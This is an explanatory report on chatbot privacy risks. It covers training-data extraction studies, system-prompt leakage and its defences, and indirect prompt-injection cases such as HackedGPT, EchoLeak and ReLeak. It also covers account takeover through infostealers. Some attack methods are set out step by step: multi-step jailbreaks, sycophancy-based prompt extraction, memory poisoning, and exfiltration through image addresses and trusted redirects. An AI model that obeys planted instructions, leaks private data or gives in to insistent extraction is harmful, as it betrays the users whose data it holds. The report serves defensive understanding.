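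A jailbreak can expose other people's data when a chatbot can read more than its user is allowed to see. Suppose a clinic's chatbot searches patient records through one account that can read all of them, and the system prompt tells the model to show patients only their own. A jailbreak that overrides this instruction can reach everyone's records. If the clinic's software instead verifies the user's identity and limits the search to that user's records, the same jailbreak returns only the attacker's own file.

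### Memorised text in the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token better. For some passages, especially ones that occur many times in the training data, the model learns to predict every token correctly and can reproduce the passage word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights store a passage in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to output it. Models also memorise passages that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attack does not prove that the model has not memorised the data.

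Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a commercial chatbot in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*. They gave ChatGPT people's names and asked for their email addresses and phone numbers. Many of the names came from the emails of the failed energy company Enron, about half a million of which are public and probably in the training data. They compared a plain request, a role-play jailbreak and a multi-step prompt. The multi-step prompt included a made-up earlier reply in which ChatGPT accepted the jailbreak, and it invited ChatGPT to guess.

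Li and colleagues asked a model for the email addresses of 88 Enron staff. On the first answer, a plain request recovered none, role-play recovered 26, and a multi-step prompt recovered 37. Taking the most common of five answers raised the total to 52, or 59%. But most of these addresses consist of a first name, a last name and the company's domain, so the model could have built them from the name alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that success with patterned addresses does not prove memorisation. For 100 addresses outside Enron's domain, the model offered up to 98 answers and got none right. It recovered two of 50 university addresses and no complete phone number out of 350.

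The same researchers got far more from New Bing, which combined a ChatGPT model with web search. Without any jailbreak, it gave the right email address for 47 of 50 academics and the right phone number for 24. They suspect it found these details on the academics' web pages. For someone looking for a person's contact details, the search tool was much more useful than the information stored in the model's weights.

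In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues collected whatever text ChatGPT would release rather than asking for particular facts. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were part of passages copied from the web. Asking it to repeat one word endlessly could make it lose its chat behaviour and produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. This raised the rate of copied text about 150-fold.

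The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information, counting names and social media handles as well as phone numbers and addresses, and found that 16.9% contained details that also appeared in their copy of the web. An attacker could not choose whose details came out. The method worked on only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

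The same researchers also found that a standard test can miss most of the text an attack can extract. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already produced every one. *Retracing the Past* (2025) links the release of such passages to moments when a model is very uncertain about the next token, and describes an attack that deliberately creates this uncertainty.

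### Whole books from the models of 2025

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers resubmitted the first request with random changes to its spelling and word order until one version worked. Repeated attempts like these can succeed even when each one is unlikely to.

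These were their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| Model | Versions tried before the jailbreak worked | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
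| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its run gives limited evidence of what else it had memorised. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that, according to an earlier study, another model had heavily memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. A letter that appeared once on an obscure web page should be much harder to extract than a famous novel.

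When the researchers' 90-day notice period ended in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models now have successors, and the percentages may not hold for the newer models.

Filters that compare a reply with known text can catch exact copying but little else. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts an experiment with a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of the training data. Slightly altered prompts that asked for a change of style still extracted the memorised information. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some of Ahmed and colleagues' early runs on Gemini, but they got past it by changing their settings and instructions.

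Fine-tuned models carry more risk. Du and colleagues review membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data, not to recover its text. In rigorous tests on a model's original training data, these attacks do no better than guessing, partly because the model usually sees each item only once. They work markedly better on fine-tuning data, because those collections are smaller and the model often goes through them several times. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records should therefore expect more leakage than has been measured in general models. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the weights, reduces the risk but can make the model less useful.

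### How researchers tell a leak from an invention

A model that has learned what email addresses look like can make up new ones indefinitely. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue a sentence leading up to an address almost always supplies one, whether or not the address exists. The researchers therefore counted only addresses they could find in the training data. They gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, a blank email header 5,000 times and got an average of 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron emails.

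Researchers usually count longer text as leaked only if at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, match exactly. Nasr and colleagues checked this threshold by comparing new news articles with older training collections. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, they searched for matches in nine terabytes of public web text instead. This search missed many leaks. Of 494 outputs that they also checked by hand with Google, 150 contained text from the web, but the first search had found only 70.

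A good experiment also includes text that the model cannot have memorised. Ahmed and colleagues tried their method on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and it failed, as it should. They also found that a model can invent a convincing continuation. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and similar events, but it scored zero because no passage matched the book closely enough to count. *RECAP* (2025) used a similar check for a method that improves its extraction attempts through feedback. The method beat the best earlier one by 78% on copyrighted text but brought no clear gain on passages outside the training data, so the feedback was probably not revealing the text to the model.

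Without such checks, the figures can mislead. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper objects that the paper counted matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, sometimes in the book's own phrases. The researchers removed some of this overlap, and Cooper accepts that their longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper helped develop rival measures and so is not neutral. But the objection is easy to test by running the same procedure on a book that was not in the models' training data, and the paper includes no such control.

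Phone numbers and email addresses are far too short for the 50-token rule. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead examined how much of the answer the prompt already revealed. They gave models the 100 tokens that preceded each item in the training data, in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Nearly all of these successes came from prompts that contained most of the answer, such as a fax number one or two digits different from the phone number. When the researchers excluded such prompts, the success rate fell almost to zero.

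Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the leakage of personal data. Their evidence is strong for attacks that ask for a named person's details, but it comes from small multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It also doesn't account for the 374 Enron addresses, because the blank header used to extract them contained nobody's name. Both results are probably right, since a model can release real addresses at random, especially from a collection it learned well, and still be nearly useless for looking up a specific person.

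### Real phone numbers from current chatbots

In 2026, chatbots have exposed people's phone numbers without anyone attempting a jailbreak. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on an MIT Technology Review article, describes a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out the developer's number. In November, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported a similar case in Spain, where an engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses.

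The number in these cases was real but its connection to the business was false, so they are not clearly leaks or inventions. Gizmodo reports that such numbers are assumed to come from training data. A chatbot might also find a number on the web, as New Bing did in 2023, or produce a string of digits that happens to be someone's number. The person who gets the calls suffers the same nuisance in each case, but the remedy depends on the source. A website's owner can take down a page, while removing one fact from a model's weights is much harder.

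### System prompts and uploaded files

Text in the context window is easier to extract than text in the weights because the context window contains an exact copy. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) measured how often ten models revealed this text. They built a question-answering service whose prompt contained instructions and two short documents on news, finance, law or medicine. Their attacker first asked a normal question and added a request for the prompt. In the next turn, the attacker repeated the request, complaining that the model had forgotten part of its task. This exploits sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in when a user insists that they are wrong.

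The models leaked instructions or documents in 17.7% of attempts after the first request and in 86.2% after the follow-up. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, so it would have ranked as the safest of the ten in a test that stopped after one turn. The documents leaked nearly as often as the instructions. After the follow-up, the seven closed models leaked both in about 68% of attempts and only the documents in another 5%.

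Agarwal and colleagues then added defences, with these leak rates.

| Defence | Closed models, first request | Closed models, follow-up | Open models, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 82.2% | 92.7% |
| Tags marking each part of the prompt | 22.6% | 85.6% | 97.5% |
| An instruction to keep the prompt secret | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.3% |
| A second model that rewrites the user's message | 0.3% | 49.8% | 84.8% |
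| All seven defences together | 0.0% | 5.3% | 59.8% |

Rewriting worked well on the first message because the second model kept the genuine question and removed the request attached to it. The follow-up contained only the request, which often remained after rewriting. Even a 5.3% success rate is high when a secret has to leak only once. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about two times in three. The risk varied by model, though, and the combined defences worked well on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

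Agarwal and colleagues counted a leak when a reply contained at least 90% of the instructions or documents, measured by words in the same order. They compared this rule with human labels on 200 replies. It missed no leaks, but only 64% of the leaks it flagged after the first request were real, compared with 96% after the follow-up. They say this probably makes their first-turn figures too low. But false alarms would make those figures too high, so the true jump between turns may be even larger than they report. Most of the models date from 2023, so the absolute rates are now mainly of historical interest.

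Newer work still finds this weakness. OpenAI lets people build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to system prompt extraction. The files are also at risk, and Agarwal and colleagues cite separate work on extracting them. The 2026 study itself used a capture-the-flag contest, in which the attacker tries to recover a hidden secret, and eight in ten models leaked theirs. Planting a unique string as the secret makes a leak easy to recognise, because a model is very unlikely to guess it.

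Researchers often cannot check a system prompt extracted from a real product because they don't have the original. *Just Ask* (2026) used an automated agent to extract system prompts from five commercial assistants. Two of them, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have public source code that contains the real prompt. The agent's version of the Gemini CLI prompt scored 0.872 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. This makes the prompts extracted from the closed products more believable, though it does not confirm them. In a separate test, a defence written to counter the attack reduced extraction quality by only 18.4%.

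Operators can also screen incoming messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that gives each message a risk score. It handles simple attempts well, including indirect ones that get the model to complete or echo a template. It is weaker against attackers who adapt over several turns, the method that gave Agarwal and colleagues their highest leak rates.

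### Should operators treat system prompts as public?

The reasons for treating system prompts as public are mostly practical. An operator who assumes that strangers will read the prompt will not put a password, a customer's details or an API key in it, or depend on a rule that fails once people know about it. Some prompts, including those of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, are already public, and both products work without secrecy. Publishing prompts would also let users see what a chatbot has been told to avoid or promote.

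An operator may spend months testing a prompt that a competitor could copy in a minute. Agarwal and colleagues add that leaked prompts can show an attacker how a system is built and which outside services it calls. The prompts extracted for *Just Ask* contained rules against jailbreaks and descriptions of what the content filters covered, which would help an attacker plan a way around those safeguards.

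These are good reasons not to publish a prompt, but operators cannot safely depend on its secrecy. Hiding the prompt takes little effort and slows down casual attackers, but a determined attacker will probably get most of it and can then share it with everyone else. It is therefore sensible to design the system as if the prompt were public. The same applies to files attached to a custom GPT, since anyone who can question the chatbot about a file may be able to get its text.

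## How can a hidden instruction make a chatbot send out its user's data?

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or a file and waits for someone else's chatbot to read them. The attacker never writes to the chatbot, as they would have to do to extract a system prompt. The victim is the user, because the chatbot carries out the attacker's instructions with the user's own access.

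Suppose the tenant with the eviction notice asks ChatGPT to summarise a blog post on housing law. A stranger has left a comment under the post containing instructions for an AI model. ChatGPT reads the post and the comment together. If it follows the instructions, it may send details from the conversation, or from its saved memories about the tenant, to the stranger's server, while the tenant sees what looks like a normal summary.

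### From planted text to stolen data

The attacker first has to plant the instruction, which is usually easy because anyone can publish a page, comment on a blog or send an email. The chatbot then has to read it. A comment works only when someone asks the chatbot about that page, but an email can sit unopened until the chatbot searches the mailbox for something else. Next, the model has to follow the instruction, which it may do because it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

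The attack also requires private data that the model can read on the user's behalf. This data can come from the current conversation, memory or connected accounts such as email.

Finally, the data has to reach the attacker. A web address can carry extra text after the name of the site, and the server that receives a request can record the whole address. If the model writes a link to the attacker's server and puts the user's data in the address, the attacker receives the data when the user clicks. An image with such an address doesn't need a click, because the browser fetches images automatically to display them. A chatbot that can open web pages, save files or run code may also contact the attacker's server itself, in which case the request comes from the provider's computers. Researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim doesn't have to click on or open anything.

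| Step | What would stop the theft here | What that would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Keep outsiders' text out of everything the chatbot can read | No summaries of web pages or incoming email |
| Reading | Let the chatbot open only items that the user has picked and checked | No searching across a mailbox or the web |
| Following | Build a model that never obeys text it retrieves | Nobody knows how to guarantee this |
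| Gathering | Keep private data out of any conversation that includes outsiders' text | No answers that need both |
| Sending | Block every request to outside addresses | No live web pages, and fewer images and connected apps |

Any one of these measures would be enough if it worked completely. A model that follows the planted text but can't reach private data has none to leak. If it can reach the data but can't send it out, it can only show users their own information. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta", and had already seen such attacks in a dozen products.

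A filter that stops most hidden instructions can still leave many users exposed. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts, and 10,000 people ask their chatbots to summarise the same web page containing a hidden instruction. If the failures occur at random, about 100 people will have their data sent out. Account bans and rate limits slow down jailbreakers but don't help against this attack, because the victims make the requests.

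### HackedGPT

In November 2025 the security company Tenable published seven flaws and attack techniques it had found in ChatGPT. Its report, *HackedGPT*, shows how an attacker could combine them to get past two of OpenAI's existing defences. The first was isolation, in which ChatGPT opened web pages through a second model, SearchGPT, that had no access to the user's memories or conversation. The second was a check called url_safe, which removed links it classed as unsafe before the user saw them.

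Three of the seven flaws let an attacker get instructions to ChatGPT. The researchers left instructions in the comments of their own test blogs, and SearchGPT followed them when asked for a summary. They also built a website with humorous information about their team and showed the instructions only to OpenAI's browsing software. ChatGPT found the site when they asked about the team, without being given the address. The researchers chose an obscure subject to make this easier, and an attacker targeting a popular question would have to compete with established sites. Third, an attacker could write a message into the address of a link to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT submitted the message as soon as someone clicked the link.

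The fourth flaw bypassed url_safe, which always allowed bing.com addresses. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that forward visitors to the listed site, so any site listed on Bing had an address that passed the check. These addresses can't be altered to carry extra data, so the researchers got a page listed for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT load the pages in an order that spelled out the data. This is slow, since a ten-letter surname takes ten requests, but it is enough to steal a name or a short code.

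Two more techniques got around SearchGPT's isolation. SearchGPT had no access to the user's private data, but its answer became part of the conversation, which ChatGPT read before its next reply. Instructions in that answer appeared on ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them. Tenable calls this conversation injection. A display bug hid the instructions from the user, because the website didn't show certain text at the start of a code block.

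The seventh technique made the attack persist. SearchGPT's answer could get ChatGPT to save a false memory that the user wanted private information included in every reply, in a form that would leak it. ChatGPT adds memories to the system prompt in every conversation, so the leak continued in new chats and on later days, even if the user never returned to the poisoned page. To stop it, the user has to find and delete the false memory, which may not look out of place because ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked.

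Tenable combined the flaws into four demonstrations.

| Demonstration | What the victim does | What happens | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Asks for a summary of a blog post and clicks a link in the reply | The link opens a malicious site | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Blog comment | Asks for a summary, then sends another message | Private data leaves through image requests | GPT-5 |
| Web search | Asks an ordinary question | The attacker's text controls the answer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
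| Memory | Falls for one of the other attacks, then keeps using ChatGPT | Private data leaves with every reply | GPT-4o |

It is only partly clear which flaws OpenAI fixed. Tenable reported all of them to OpenAI and worked with the company to fix some. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reports that OpenAI had fixed some in GPT-5 and that others remained. The table roughly shows which attacks still worked at the time. Tenable showed the memory attack only on the older model, which could mean that OpenAI had blocked the attack or that nobody repeated the test. ChatGPT has since moved to newer models, so these results describe the product as of late 2025.

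Microsoft's Copilot has also been vulnerable to memory poisoning. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a set of flaws that the security company Varonis disclosed in August 2026. The attack combined malicious links with persistent false memories to get sensitive data out of Copilot. Microsoft has patched the flaws.

### An unread email in Microsoft Copilot

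Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's work email, documents and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send it text by emailing one of them. In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak, listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

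*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got through a series of defences. Microsoft used classifiers to keep prompt injections away from the model. Aim's researchers got their email past the classifiers by addressing its instructions to the recipient and never mentioning AI. This kind of attack is hard to detect because real work emails are also full of instructions to their readers.

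Copilot also had to retrieve the email. The researchers wrote a long one covering many everyday workplace topics, so that a wide range of questions would each match some part of it. The instructions had the model pick out the most sensitive information itself, so an attacker didn't need to know in advance what the victim had.

Getting the data out took several more steps. Copilot removed outside links and images from its replies, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser then applied a content security policy, a list of the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one of its services would fetch content from other addresses on request. An image request to Teams could therefore carry the data to the attacker. Copilot might have exposed the email by listing it as a source, but the email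 included an instruction not to mention it.

The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context window, including earlier messages and any files it had fetched. According to Ravia, no setting a company's administrators could change would have prevented it. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out the fix by the time it was publicly disclosed, as Willison notes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

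The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that researches a question over many steps. After a user connected Deep Research to Gmail, an email with visually hidden instructions got it to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with their contents written into it. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it.

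Aim's team, now part of Cato Networks, reported three new zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three again began with an email that the victim never opened, and Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the attacks in detail.

| Way out | How the data left | Fixed in 2026 |
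|---|---|---|
| Code | Copilot ran a program that got past the network block on its sandbox (a closed-off area for running code) | 17 September |
| Files | Copilot saved a document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's background processing later opened it | 11 November |
| Images | Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image | 15 November |

Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. The last fix came about three and a half months after Cato's first report.

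ReLeak is strong evidence that patching has limits, because Cato's researchers attacked Copilot in the same way a year after Microsoft had fixed the original flaw. An outsider's email could still reach the model and control what it did. Copilot had also gained features for saving files and running code, which gave the attacker more ways to get data out. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, but Microsoft accepted and patched all three flaws.

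### How well the defences hold

Providers mainly try to keep untrusted text apart from trusted text by screening it for instructions and by having a model with no access to private data read it. EchoLeak and ReLeak defeated the screening, while HackedGPT defeated the isolation because SearchGPT's answer went back into the main conversation. Isolation can still work only if the system treats the isolated model's answer as untrusted too. That is difficult when the user has asked for a summary, because the answer has to go into the conversation.

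Ravia proposes that a defence check whether text from outside an organisation is making the model use data from inside it, which Ravia calls a scope violation, rather than whether the text looks like an attack. The idea resembles the access rules in ordinary software, but it is harder to apply to a language model because the model reads all the text together. Aim sells a tool based on the idea, and Ravia reports no test of how often it works.

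Restricting the addresses a chatbot can contact doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The weakness in these cases was the list of trusted sites. OpenAI trusted Bing and Microsoft trusted Teams, but both services would forward a visitor or a request to another site. A provider therefore has to check what each trusted site will fetch or forward, which is difficult because large companies run so many services.

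Asking users to approve risky actions helps when they can see what is about to happen. Zero-click attacks bypass this approval because browsers load images without asking permission. Even a visible request can mislead someone who doesn't know that the chatbot has read hostile text. OpenAI seems to share this concern. Users can normally approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, but OpenAI's strictest setting removes that option.

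That setting, Lockdown Mode, is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. The company released it to organisations in February and to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It targets the last step of the theft by turning off agent mode and deep research and limiting ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages. The model can still read a page containing a hidden instruction, but it can't use live browsing to contact the attacker's server.

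According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, memory and file uploads still work when the mode is on, so a malicious file can still distort an answer. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators decide which connected apps stay on. OpenAI warns them about apps that can write data where an outsider might see it, because a model could leak a secret by posting it there. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

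*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page it has written. The preview runs in a sandbox that should stop it from contacting outside sites without the user's consent. Check Point found that a pop-up window could escape the sandbox and send out the contents of the chat. An attacker could set this up through a crafted prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat, and in the desktop app the theft needed no click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

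Lockdown Mode is still useful despite this bypass. Check Point exploited an ordinary software bug, which engineers can find and fix, and the mode blocks many other routes for sending data out. Blocking those routes is probably a better basis for security than trying to recognise every malicious instruction. But the provider has to block all of them, and each new feature can add another. We also can't tell from the published bypasses how often attacks fail, because researchers report the attempt that worked.

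OpenAI does not promise a complete solution to prompt injection, which it calls "a challenging research problem", and it says Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". In February it said that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and it began labelling those features "Elevated Risk". It plans to remove each label once security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use. Tenable expects no systematic fix in the near future, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that there may never be one.

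### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers found HackedGPT, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ReLeak and the Lockdown Mode bypass, and reported them to the companies concerned. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knows of no real attacks using the ReLeak flaws. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of that flaw, credits private disclosure and a patch before publication with preventing harm.

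However, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use this technique against AI agents. This is evidence that they were preparing attacks, but it does not show that anyone has lost data.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because these attacks can leave little for a victim to notice. Tenable's test website showed its instructions only to OpenAI's software, so a person who visited it would have seen nothing wrong. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than a lack of customer reports would be, because Microsoft runs the service and can better look for signs of an attack.

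## How are chatbot accounts taken over?

In an account takeover, a stranger gets into someone's account and the service treats the stranger as the account's owner. The stranger can then read the chat history immediately, without having to trick the model with a hidden instruction.

### Ways in

In phishing, the thief sends a message that seems to come from the chatbot's provider, with a link to a copy of its login page. The victim types in a password, and perhaps a code from a phone. The thief can pass both to the real site within seconds and keep the session token it returns.

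Thieves can also exploit reused passwords without contacting the victim. If the tenant with the eviction notice uses the same password for ChatGPT and an online shop, and the shop's customer records leak, a thief can try that password on ChatGPT. A thief can also try a stolen ChatGPT password on the victim's other accounts. IBM warns that criminals use passwords from low-value personal accounts to get into work accounts.

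An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, session tokens and other data from an infected device. People usually install it themselves, mistaking it for something else. Okta, a company that sells login security, found a case in stolen data in which the victim had downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game.

Criminals now use the popularity of chatbots to lure victims. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers bought search ads aimed at people looking for the Claude app. The ads led to shared chats on Claude's real website, where the attackers persuaded readers to run commands that installed an infostealer. TechRadar's *Infostealers are being disguised as Claude Code* reports that the security company Kaspersky found fake download sites for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

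Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* reports that the company Flashpoint recorded 7.4 million devices infected with infostealers in the first half of 2026, up 27% from the previous six months. The 1.7 billion stolen credentials were for all kinds of websites and averaged about 230 per device.

A thief who controls the victim's email may not need any of this. Many services let people recover an account by email, and Claude also uses email for ordinary logins. According to Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*, users sign in through Google or with a link sent to their email address, and they can't set a password. Someone who gets into that email or Google account can therefore get into the Claude account too.

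### Why a stolen session token defeats the second factor

A thief who loads a copied session token into another browser bypasses the password and the second factor, because the service checks those only at login. Some services look for signs of theft, such as a user who appears in two distant countries within an hour. Okta describes criminal tools that avoid detection by imitating the victim's browser and routing the connection through another location.

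Whether a token stops working when the user signs out also depends on its type. Some tokens are random strings that the server looks up in a database, so the service can cancel one by deleting its entry. Others carry a digital signature and a list of what the holder may do, and the company's servers can verify them without using a central database. A signed token may therefore keep working after the user signs out, until it expires. Most of the signed tokens that Okta examined lasted between a few minutes and an hour. But the browser also stores a longer-lived token that it uses to get new ones, and malware can copy that too.

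### What a thief gets

A thief who takes over a chatbot account can gain access to years of conversations, uploaded files, saved memories and any services the user has connected. If the user has linked an email account to ChatGPT, for example, the thief can ask ChatGPT to search it. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), which describes accounts that hold sensitive context and are central to a user's connected tools.

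*Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* (Hurley, 2026) quotes IBM's Ryan Anschutz, who compares the threat to the takeover of a company email account. An intruder can watch quietly and learn what the company is developing. James Shank of the security company Expel adds that an intruder could insert instructions to distort the answers employees get.

Criminals also want the computing power. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Axios that criminals have been reselling stolen chatbot logins since late 2022 (*AI accounts become the new attack surface*, 2026). An employee's account also helps attackers avoid notice, because security staff expect AI agents to be active at odd hours.

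In a 2026 campaign against Claude users, the attackers seem to have mainly wanted computing power. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that someone was using stolen login sessions to get into accounts and "consume their usage". Some victims saw their usage limits refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. A thief could also spend the victim's prepaid credits and, if automatic top-ups were on, trigger more purchases. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes a related fraud in which thieves use hijacked accounts to buy gifts with the victim's saved card.

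Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions, removed saved cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. It didn't mention stolen conversations in its warning, but a thief who could use Claude through a stolen session would normally be able to see the chat history too.

### How many chatbot logins are for sale?

The best-known early count of stolen ChatGPT logins came from Group-IB, a security company in Singapore. It found more than 101,100 in infostealer data offered for sale between June 2022 and May 2023 (The Hacker News, 2023). Sellers package the data from each infected device as a "log", and Group-IB counted the logs that contained a ChatGPT login. The monthly count rose from 2,766 in December 2022 to 26,802 in May 2023, according to Dark Reading's *100K+ Infected Devices Leak ChatGPT Accounts to the Dark Web*.

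Greenberg's *Over 100k ChatGPT Credentials Found on Dark Web* gives a count of 74 for June 2022, the first month of the series and five months before ChatGPT came out. Those were presumably logins for OpenAI's earlier services, so the series probably counts all kinds of OpenAI accounts, not just ChatGPT ones. Group-IB's next figure was about 225,000 for January to October 2023, according to ZeroSecurity. The two periods overlap by five months, so the totals can't be added together.

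IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* reports that over 300,000 ChatGPT credentials were for sale in 2025, but that none of those posted still worked. They matched infections and leaked collections from 2024 and earlier. The figure is therefore a count of what sellers advertised, and is little evidence of how many accounts a buyer could have opened. The finding that none worked is more believable because IBM sells security services and would gain from a more alarming result.

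Old logins reappear for sale partly because criminals repackage them. Constella's *The Rise of Service-Centric Credential Compilations* describes sellers who sort old infostealer data into lists for a single service, such as ChatGPT or Netflix. The same login can then appear in several lists, which inflates any count of offers. Sellers also exaggerate how many accounts they have. In February 2025, one claimed to have more than 20 million, over 60 times IBM's count for the whole year.

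Even if the count of 300,000 credentials is accurate, it amounts to about one for every 2,700 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, by Hurley's figure. But such counts can also be too low. IBM also looked for Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude credentials, but could not identify accounts on services that rely on another company's login. Someone who signs in to ChatGPT through Google has no ChatGPT password to steal, but their session token can still be stolen.

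Okta's August 2026 count is more useful because it covers these tokens. Criminals give away some stolen data to attract subscribers, and Okta searched one such collection, released on 2 August, from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It counted the tokens that had not expired by that day.

| Provider | Session tokens | Not expired | Machines | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 | 71% |
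| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 | 7% |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 | 0.6% |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 26 | 0.4% |

OpenAI is missing from the table because it encrypts its tokens in a different format. A separate search found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Google uses one login for Gemini, Gmail and its other services, so a thief with a Google token may well get into Gemini, but many of the machines' users may never have used it. The Anthropic figure is a better guide to chatbot users.

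An unexpired token may also fail, because the user or the provider may have cancelled it, and Okta does not report testing any. One free collection may also differ from the data that criminals sell. Still, 164 unexpired tokens for one chatbot company in a single free collection are stronger evidence of a current danger than 300,000 passwords that no longer work.

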